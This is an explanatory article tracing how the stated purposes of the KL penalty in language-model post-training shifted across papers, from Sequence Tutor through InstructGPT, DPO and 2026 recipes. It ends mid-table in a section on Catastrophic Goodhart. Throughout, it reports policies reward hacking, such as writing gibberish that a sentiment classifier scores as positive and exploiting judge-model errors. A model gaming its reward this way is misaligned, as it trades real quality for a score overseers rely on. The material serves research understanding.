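# How the stated purposes of alignment training techniques change after publication

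## The training pipeline, and what counts as a change of purpose

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Its developers then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to answer questions, give the kind of answer people prefer and decline certain requests. Researchers introduced post-training techniques one paper at a time, mostly since the late 2010s, and explained in each paper what the technique was for. Other groups then adopted the techniques and often explained their purpose differently.

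The KL penalty, which discourages a model in training from moving far from the model it started from, is a good example. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to language models trained on human preferences and listed three purposes: to keep the output varied, to keep it within the range where the automatic scorer was reliable and, in some tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the first two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave only one, to limit how far the model could over-exploit the scorer. The penalty has the same formula in all three papers. Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano co-wrote all three, so the list is very unlikely to have shrunk because newcomers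 misread the original.

### The three-stage recipe

Most later accounts of post-training start from the three-stage procedure that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. Lambert (2026) treats it as the canonical recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. By the usual measure, loss on held-out examples, the model was overfitting after one pass over this data. The researchers still made 16 passes because further passes kept improving both human ratings and reward model scores.

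A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to score responses. It stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to consult at every training step. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields every pair it contains, from 6 pairs up to 36. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, training minimises

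loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 1 point above another, the reward model is predicting a 73% chance that a person would prefer it. A gap of 2 points means 88%. Only the gaps carry meaning, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point (they used the average score of the contractors' own responses). The scores are a rough guide. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted the choices of the others about 70% of the time.

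The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. The model in training is now the policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. It begins as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy, π₀, stays frozen and serves as the reference model. The policy responds to prompts from a set of about 31,000, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts it in small steps to raise the average of

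r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the penalty subtracts 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points, from the reward for that response, and only a higher score can offset it. In the variant that became the standard InstructGPT, the researchers also mixed in some ordinary next-word training, because reinforcement learning had lowered results on public benchmarks. Human judges preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

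### Distance, overoptimization and reward hacking

The logarithm in the penalty, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely write. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. At 1 nat, a typical response from the policy is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. At 6 nats the factor is about 400, and at 10 nats about 22,000.

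Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, illustrates the scale of these numbers. Its distance from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked with values up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested their predictions at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much farther from the reference model than best-of-n does for the same gain, so distance in nats is a poor way to compare training methods.

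Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization, in which further training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. Having people judge quality throughout would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

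Reward hacking is a related idea that means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Some authors use "reward hacking" and "overoptimization" interchangeably, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies both to performance that levels off or declines past a certain KL budget. They are kept separate here because overoptimization is a pattern in a graph of two scores, while reward hacking is a kind of behaviour. Reward hacking doesn't require a learned reward model, since a program can pass a faulty set of tests without doing its job.

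### The recipe in 2026

Current models are still trained in three recognisable stages, though much has been added to them. The largest addition is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking an answer, for example by running code against a test suite. Lambert dates the term to Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in autumn 2024. There it referred to a short final stage on about 10,000 prompts, after SFT and preference training. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made such rewards central to training its R1 model, which began with a round of SFT on worked reasoning that the company called a "cold start".

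Several developers now train a set of specialist models and merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model supplies, word by word, the probabilities that the student should match. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten such teachers, each trained by SFT and then reinforcement learning. Simple checkers score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself, which judges responses against written criteria. The merging step draws the student towards its teachers by minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences between them. The KL penalty uses the same quantity for nearly the opposite purpose, to hold a model near its starting point.

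Other teams have kept more of the older design. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's researchers put distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning, which still includes human feedback and reward models alongside verifiers. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, conventional reward models and models that write out their evaluations, partly because its developers consider conventional reward models more open to reward hacking. They also removed the KL penalty from their reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement".

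Closed laboratories disclose much less. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the aim of post-training as a whole is an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution, and mentions that crowd workers select preferred responses. It does not describe the stages or give a reason for each. Any history of stated purposes therefore relies heavily on groups that publish their training recipes.

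### Three questions about one method

Three questions about a technique require different evidence: why its authors introduced it, why later users say they use it, and what it measurably does. A single sentence in a paper, such as "we add a penalty to mitigate overoptimization", often seems to cover all three.

We can learn from the first paper on a method why its authors introduced it, or at least what reasons they were willing to publish. Identifying that paper can take some care. For example, Ziegler and colleagues took the KL constraint from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, so theirs is the first paper on the constraint only for language models trained on explicit human comparisons.

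To learn why later users apply a technique, one reads later papers, textbooks and code documentation. Lambert, in the textbook's overview of training, ties the KL penalty to drift from the starting model and to overoptimization, and does not mention variety there. Such an omission is weak evidence that the purpose has changed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their reinforcement learning stage followed the 2020 summarization work, and spent one sentence on the penalty. They may have stopped believing that it kept the output varied, or they may have seen no need to repeat it. Code can include even less explanation. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the history of seven open-source training frameworks and found that one of them, TRL, sets the strength of the KL penalty to zero by default. Someone who trains a model with that setting drops the penalty without stating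 a reason, and perhaps without noticing.

Measuring a component's effect requires an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or vary that component and hold the rest fixed. Gao and colleagues did this for the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same whatever the strength of the penalty, and they compared its effect to stopping the training early. The result partly supports the purpose that Ouyang and colleagues stated. The penalty does keep a policy from going too far, but in this experiment stopping early could have done the same. The finding comes from one set-up with an artificial judge, and the researchers warned that it might be sensitive to the training settings. It also concerns only overoptimization, so whether the penalty keeps the output varied needs a separate measurement.

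### Narrowing, replacement and re-derivation

Stated purposes change in a few ways. In narrowing, a method starts with several stated reasons and people later cite only one of them, as happened with the KL penalty between 2019 and 2022. In replacement, a later reason takes the place of the first. SFT comes close to this. Ouyang and colleagues introduced their SFT models as baselines, which reinforcement learning then improved, while Lambert presents SFT as the stage that teaches a model the question-and-answer format. In re-derivation, someone obtains the same formula from different assumptions, which gives it a new meaning. For instance, the penalized reward above also follows from Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior.

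A new method for an old purpose does not count as a change of purpose. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but Lambert describes it as solving the same optimization problem as the recipe above with fewer components. The KL divergence in DeepSeek's merging step also does not count as a new purpose for the KL penalty, because the two share little beyond a formula for distance.

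A stated reason may change through error, as when a writer copies one reason from somebody else's summary and omits the others, although the method still does what they described. It may also change because an experiment or a proof revealed something the original authors did not know. Or it may change because circumstances did, as clearly happened with the KL penalty. The penalty's third purpose, coherence, applied to tasks in which Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. Stiennon and colleagues had people judge whole summaries, so that reason no longer applied. The omission of variety from the list by 2022 is harder to justify, because nothing in the new task made a loss of variety less likely.

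Verifiable rewards changed the circumstances again. When a program checks the answer, there is no learned scorer that could become unreliable as the policy changes, so the one purpose that Ouyang and colleagues gave for the penalty no longer applies. That does not fully explain the penalty's removal from *GLM-5*, because judge models supply some of the rewards in that reasoning stage, and a policy can learn to exploit a judge model's errors. The developers said they removed the penalty for speed, which leaves open what, if anything, it had still been preventing.

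## The KL penalty: its first purposes and its re-derivation as Bayesian inference

Researchers used the KL penalty in computer-generated music before anyone applied it to language models trained on human preferences. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) started with a small neural network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to stretches of excessive repetition. The researchers wanted to correct this with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. But a melody can follow all of these rules and still be dull, so the network also had to retain what it had learned from the songs.

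They found a method in stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems that behave partly at random. One branch of it, KL control, concerns an agent that collects rewards but pays a cost for departing from a "prior policy", meaning some default way of behaving. Jaques and colleagues took a frozen copy of the trained network as the prior policy p and trained a new policy q to maximise

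(average reward) / c − KL(q ‖ p)

Multiplying by c doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives the objective that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, with c in place of β.

Jaques and colleagues adapted two existing methods that penalized KL divergence for other reasons. Ψ-learning measured divergence from the policy at the previous iteration, to keep each update small. G-learning measured it from a policy that chooses uniformly at random, to counter a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Jaques and colleagues instead measured it from a model trained on data, which gave the penalty a new purpose of preserving what that model had learned. They added that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted" and that the penalty encourages variety as a by-product.

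The variety comes from one half of the penalty. For a policy π and a reference model π₀, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + average, over responses y from π, of log π₀(y|x)

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, so the first part rewards variety. The second part rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Much of the disagreement about the penalty's purpose arises because different authors have different parts in mind.

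To check whether the penalty preserved anything, Jaques and colleagues trained one network on the music rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, a probability of about 0.026, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The networks trained with the prior policy stayed above this level through three million training steps, and excessive repetition almost vanished. In a study with 192 ratings, listeners also preferred these networks' melodies to the original network's. One of the preferred networks was trained with the log-probability part but not the entropy part, and listeners rated it about as highly as the best network trained with both. This is only weak evidence that the entropy part is unnecessary, because the researchers put randomness back in when they generated the melodies.

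A second experiment, on strings of characters that represent drug-like molecules, was less reassuring. The network could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom repeatedly or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties by hand to stop it. Even then, it tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The researchers attributed this partly to the high scores of such molecules and partly to carbon already being very likely under the original network. A penalty for departing from the original network does little to prevent errors that the original network is already likely to make.

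### The purposes OpenAI gave

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The briefest of their three stated purposes is that the penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus". This could refer to exploration during training or to variety in the finished model's output. Entropy bonuses are standard in reinforcement learning and are usually meant to encourage exploration, since a policy that acts somewhat randomly tries more actions and is less likely to settle early on a poor one. That variety need not remain after training. Jaques and colleagues wanted the finished model to compose varied tunes. Stiennon and colleagues mentioned both purposes a year later, writing that the penalty helps by "encouraging the policy to explore" and by deterring it from "collapsing to a single mode".

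Ziegler and colleagues also wanted the penalty to keep the policy within "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model's score. A reward model learns from people's choices among particular responses. In the simplest set-up, the reference model writes all of those responses, so a policy that moves away from the reference model also moves away from the data behind the scores. But the same paper describes another remedy: collecting new comparisons from the policy as it changes and retraining the reward model on them. The researchers retrained theirs 19 times, which helped with summarization but not with the simpler style tasks. The more a team does this, the less it can infer about what the reward model has learned from the policy's distance from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons from several sources, including the current policy and summaries written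 by people. They still said the penalty was meant to avoid outputs too different from those "the reward model has seen during training", but their fixed reference model was a less reliable guide to those outputs than it would have been in the simplest set-up.

The remaining purpose was to keep the text coherent in the style tasks, where labellers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vividly descriptive. Ziegler and colleagues called the penalty "an important part of the task definition" there, so it would be needed even if the reward model predicted the labellers' judgments perfectly.

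Ouyang and colleagues wrote only that they added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". This is close to the concern about validity, but they identified the result to avoid without giving the mechanism. Their stated purpose is also slightly broader, because a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes about familiar text as well as strange text.

Ziegler and colleagues also published samples from a model they trained without the penalty, using a classifier of positive and negative product reviews as the reward. Whatever the prompt, the model wrote nearly the same string of disconnected words, including "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated the average sample 99.97% likely to be positive. They trained a second model with an ordinary entropy bonus instead of the penalty. Its strings varied a little more but were still gibberish and scored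 just as well.

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text that the reference model assigns high probability. Adding the entropy bonus alone did not make the text coherent, so coherence must depend on the reward for likely text. However, the experiment doesn't show which of the three purposes was the real one, because the output was repetitive, incoherent and far from anything in a set of product reviews, and each purpose gave a reason to expect trouble.

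### Choosing a distance instead of a strength

Someone who uses the penalty has to choose β, and Ziegler and colleagues found that a given β did not produce a consistent result. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

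error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 12, the relative error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. This is the largest change allowed in one step, so doubling β takes at least 35 steps. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text. For summarization, the researchers returned to fixed values of β, using 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

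The controller makes the penalty work more like a limit. The researcher chooses how far the policy may move from the original model, and the controller adjusts β to keep it near that distance. This suits the purpose of keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable, if the researcher has some idea of how far that region extends. It fits less well with interpretations, discussed below, in which β has a meaning of its own.

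### The other KL term: distance from the previous policy

Reinforcement learning algorithms often contain another limit on KL divergence, which is easy to confuse with this one. Researchers had proposed such limits since at least 2003, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out a theoretical justification for one. The underlying problem is stale data. An algorithm collects experience with its current policy and uses that experience to estimate how well a changed policy would do. The estimate is trustworthy only for small changes, since a very different policy would end up in situations the data doesn't cover. The researchers proved that

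true performance of new policy ≥ estimated performance − C × (largest KL divergence between old and new policy in any situation)

where C is a constant that depends on the task. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse. The value of C that the theory recommends would make the steps very small, so the practical method, TRPO, instead caps the average divergence at each update.

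PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, is a simpler successor. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) replaced the cap with clipping, which removes the incentive to make an action more than about 20% more or less likely than it was under the previous policy. They also tested a KL penalty whose strength, β, adjusts automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target, much like Ziegler and colleagues' controller. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best version of the penalty averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39.

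Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that a KL penalty between successive policies reproduces the gradient of PPO's clipping exactly, provided that the penalty's strength varies from sample to sample. The two methods gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robotics tasks. A language model trained with PPO on the penalized reward is therefore, in effect, subject to two KL penalties, one relative to the model's starting point and one relative to the previous policy.

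PPO's step limit and the KL penalty serve different purposes. The step limit would still be useful if the reward were perfect, because it is meant to handle data sampled from an earlier version of the policy. It does not keep the policy near its starting point, since each round of updates measures distance from where that round began. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, which makes about 2,000 to 4,000 rounds, and that many small steps can add up to a large change. PPO limited the steps in their gibberish-writing models, but the policy still ended up producing "These These These".

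### The policy that the penalty aims at

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which later authors have interpreted in quite different ways. Fix a prompt x and consider every possible policy. We want the one that maximises

F(π) = average, over y from π, of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Start by taking the reference model's probabilities and multiplying each one by e^(r/β), so that high-scoring responses gain weight. The results no longer add up to 1, so divide by their total, Z(x):

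π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of this new policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now substitute this for r in F(π). The terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

F(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy.

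A small example makes the formula easier to judge. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

At β = 1, the weights before division are 0.90 for A, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.24 for B and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48 for C. They add up to 2.63, so C's share is 0.56. The policy has moved about 2 nats from the reference model, and its average score has risen from 0.14 to 2.92. At β = 5, the multiplier for C is only e, and the policy barely moves. With no penalty, the best policy always answers C.

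Ziegler and colleagues published this formula in 2019 and used it to evaluate their trained policies. With a small model and a known reward, they estimated the best possible score at each distance from the reference model and compared the policies' scores with it. After two million responses the policies scored well below the estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could make the estimate only at modest distances, because it relies on sampling responses from the reference model and reweighting them, and at large distances the responses that would get the most weight are almost never sampled. They drew no conclusion from the formula about the penalty's purpose.

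### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote that "the motivation for KL penalty is not widely understood", despite the popularity of training on human feedback. They proposed that the formula itself provides the motivation.

Korbak and colleagues argue that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, an outcome they call distribution collapse. They treat collapse as a separate problem from bad rewards or poor exploration. Even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly and training found the very best response, the policy would give only that response, which is not what people want from a language model. They partly accept that a single best answer is enough for some tasks, such as translation, but point out that a full distribution shows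 how uncertain the model is, and that methods that draw on many responses often do better than choosing the single most likely one.

Bayesian inference updates beliefs by starting from a prior, which gives the probability of each possibility before the evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The result is called the posterior. The formula for π* has this form, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the measure of fit. For example, if β = 1 and the score r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then e^r is that probability, and π* is the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive. If the reference model can write only two texts, both equally likely, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3, their posterior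 probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

Reward models trained on comparisons can be interpreted similarly, although they don't estimate so simple a quantity. If you subtract the second response's score from the first's and raise e to the result, you get the odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. At β = 1, the policy's odds between two responses are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds of human preference. In the example, the reference model's odds of B against A are 1 to 10. People prefer B by about 2.7 to 1, so the policy's odds are about 2.7 to 10.

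Ouyang and colleagues treated the penalty as a safeguard against a flawed reward model, so a perfect reward model would have made it unnecessary. On the Bayesian reading, the penalty is part of the definition of what training should produce, and it stays however good the reward becomes. If a model were trained on a perfect reward without the penalty, the first account would give no reason to expect harm, but on the Bayesian reading the model's responses would lose their variety.

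The Bayesian reading also makes it possible to choose a target distribution first and decide how to reach it afterwards. If an assistant must never swear, the target can be the reference model with the probability of every response that contains a swear word set to zero and the rest scaled up. There is no reward to maximise. One can then train a model to approximate the target, or leave the reference model unchanged and discard unacceptable responses as it produces them. Korbak and colleagues argue that this separates the failure of choosing the wrong target from that of approximating the right one badly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to approximate a target, since F(π) is highest when the divergence from π* is lowest. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference.

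Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework at all. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, whereas a related method that pulls a model towards a target distribution, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives comparable results. They attribute the recipe's success to the penalty's role in reducing divergence rather than to reward maximisation. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that maximising the reward is optional. The reward still matters as much as before, because the target π* is built from it and would otherwise just be the reference model.

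The Bayesian reading also had precedents in earlier work. Jaques and colleagues called their original network a "prior policy", and two of the three works on KL control that they cite have the word "inference" in their titles. Korbak and colleagues present their derivation as a case of an existing framework called control as inference. The connection was already in the mathematics that Jaques and colleagues borrowed, but the OpenAI papers did not include it among their reasons for the penalty.

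The Bayesian account leaves some things unexplained, including the value of β. At β = 0.1, the example's one-point difference between A and B counts as evidence of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of B. Bayes' rule would give the same result for ten independent judges who each favoured B by 2.7 to 1, but nothing in the theory justifies ten judges or any other number. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on settings of this sort. Ziegler and colleagues' controller is even harder to explain in Bayesian terms, because it changes β to hold the policy at a chosen distance, which means the evidence gets weaker whenever the policy has moved too far.

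They also mention that Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022) found that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain this. The formula for π* gives such a relationship when the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is s, the best policy at a given KL divergence, measured in nats, gains exactly s√(2·KL) in average score. But this compares finished policies trained at different penalty strengths, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked single runs as they progressed, so it is at most a hint of an explanation.

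### Turning the formula around

A year later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) contributed a more practical use of the same formula, rearranging it to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The paper gave essentially the same two reasons for the KL penalty as Stiennon and colleagues had: to keep the model where the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety instead of collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues had left out the second reason.

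The usual procedure trains a reward model and then searches for the policy that is best for it. The rearranged formula above runs the other way, from a policy to the reward for which that policy is best:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response and far too large to compute. But comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the ordinary loss for reward models gives the loss for DPO:

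loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) )

Here y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected responses. The loss contains only constants and probabilities that the two models can compute, so DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

The example confirms that the policy retains the information in the reward. At β = 1, C's probability rose from 0.01 to 0.56, a log ratio of 4.03, while A's fell from 0.90 to 0.34, a log ratio of −0.97. The difference is 5, exactly the difference between their scores. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, means that anyone who has the policy and the reference model can recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

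*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model. This is accurate for the solution that DPO aims for, which is the same π* as before, given enough comparisons covering all the possible responses. But it can mislead readers about actual training. The original penalty is computed on whatever the policy currently writes and penalizes responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, whereas the DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset.

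Suppose the dataset compares A with B many times and never includes C. The policy in the table, with probabilities of 0.34, 0.09 and 0.56, fits these comparisons perfectly. So does a policy with 0.034, 0.009 and 0.957, because dividing the probabilities of A and B by ten leaves the difference between their logarithms unchanged. The DPO loss is identical for both policies, although the second is 4.2 nats from the reference model, more than twice as far as the first. The penalized reward would have differed between them as soon as the policy began writing C.

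DPO keeps the formula but changes why it uses the reference model. The reference model is now the baseline for converting the policy's probabilities into rewards, and β sets how large a change in probability corresponds to one point of reward. Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate no longer applies as a reason in its original form, because DPO has no separate reward model. The policy can still overfit its comparisons or drift where they give no guidance, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimization would appear in DPO.

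### When the high score is a mistake

The three accounts differ most clearly when the reward model is wrong. Suppose response C, which the reward model scores at 5, is a bad answer that people would score at −1. The policy at β = 1 gives this answer more than half the time. In this small example of overoptimization, training raises the average reward-model score from 0.14 to 2.92 but lowers the average score people would give from 0.08 to −0.47.

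Raising β to 5 strengthens the penalty as a safeguard, cutting C's probability to 0.03, but it also removes most of the improvement that the reward model got right. With correct scores and β = 1, B's probability would have risen from 0.09 to 0.21, whereas at β = 5 it reaches only 0.11. The average quality at β = 5 matches the reference model's to two decimal places, so in this example the penalty prevents the damage by preventing nearly all of the learning. The penalty does not depend on whether a score is accurate, so it would have held C back just as much if C had been a brilliant answer that the reference model rarely produces.

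The penalty also gives less protection when the reward model overrates text that the reference model is already likely to write. If the reward model had wrongly given a 5 to B instead, and 0 to the others, B's probability would reach 0.94 at β = 1 and 0.21 even at β = 5, because B was already fairly likely under the reference model. The carbon chains in Jaques and colleagues' experiment were a problem of this kind. The penalty works best against errors that reward bizarre text, such as the strings of gibberish, which are probably the easiest errors for a person to spot.

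On the Bayesian reading, a probability of 0.56 for C is the correct conclusion from false evidence. Raising β would mean trusting every score less because one of them is wrong. The proper remedy is to represent the doubt about that particular score, but this only partly helps. If C is equally likely to deserve 5 or −1, the evidence for it is the average of e⁵ and e⁻¹, which is about 74 instead of 148, and the posterior still gives C a probability of 0.39. Exponentials give a lot of weight to even a small chance of an excellent answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion takes the reward model as given, and that policies can exploit its errors.

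DPO has the same problem. If the comparisons favoured C by the odds that a score of 5 implies, whether because enough people preferred it or because the labelling process was faulty, DPO's target would be the same 0.56. DPO has no separate reward model to introduce errors, but errors in the comparisons still pass directly into the policy.

Ziegler and colleagues encountered an extreme version of this when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy pulled towards natural language. Their instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only that, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They described the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. The penalty had still served one of its intended purposes,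 which was to keep the text fluent.

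## The KL penalty tested: overoptimization, verifiable rewards and forgetting

Mitigating overoptimization, the purpose that Ouyang and colleagues kept, is the easiest of the penalty's purposes to test. If the penalty serves this purpose, true quality should hold up better with it than without it. Gao and colleagues checked this with their artificial judge, a reward model from the InstructGPT project that they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

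### What the penalty does to true quality

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between a policy and its starting point. As the researchers optimized policies against the proxies, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors take over. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times larger, which corresponds to about 7.4 times as many nats. If the score peaks at 20 nats, the entire gain is gone by about 148 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so their peaks came later and higher. Policy size had little effect on where the peak came.

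The researchers set the penalty to zero in every reinforcement learning experiment except one, in which they varied its strength. The penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence from its starting point, but the gold score did not rise with it, and the penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training early would have done. They also found that PPO's limit on the size of each step slows the policy's drift from its starting point, and that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

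Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more promising in theory. If a project divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that the gold score will be higher by b·d·log k. At the original peak, four rounds would more than double the gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested.

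Later work suggests that the path a policy takes during training can matter, as well as how far it moves from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of relaxing the penalty. One replaces the frozen reference model with the current policy at intervals. The other keeps the original reference model and lowers β to β/2, β/3 and so on. The two methods have the same optimal policy if every round runs to completion. Lowering β gave clearly better results than a fixed β, but resetting the reference model did better still. According to the researchers, this is because resetting keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had proved reliable in the previous round. This is the purpose Ziegler and colleagues originally gave for the penalty, except that the reference model is now updated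 during training.

DPO also overoptimizes, even without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. It shows that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good result when the reward is flawed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. They found that the answer depends on how often the reference model produces extreme errors, and specifically on whether X is heavy-tailed. A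 quantity is heavy-tailed, as wealth is but human height is not, if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed. Pick a very high score t, and change the policy so that responses scoring above t appear with probability c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score more than t. The cost in KL divergence is about

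(c/t) × log( (c/t) / p(t) )

where p(t) is the reference model's own chance of exceeding t. As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm grows, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero. Since c can be any number, there is no limit to the reward available at almost no cost.

Here is the KL divergence needed to gain at least about 10 points with a heavy tail, where p(t) = 1/t³, and with a light tail, where p(t) = e^(−t).

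| Score to exceed | How often the new policy exceeds it | Cost with the heavy tail | Cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
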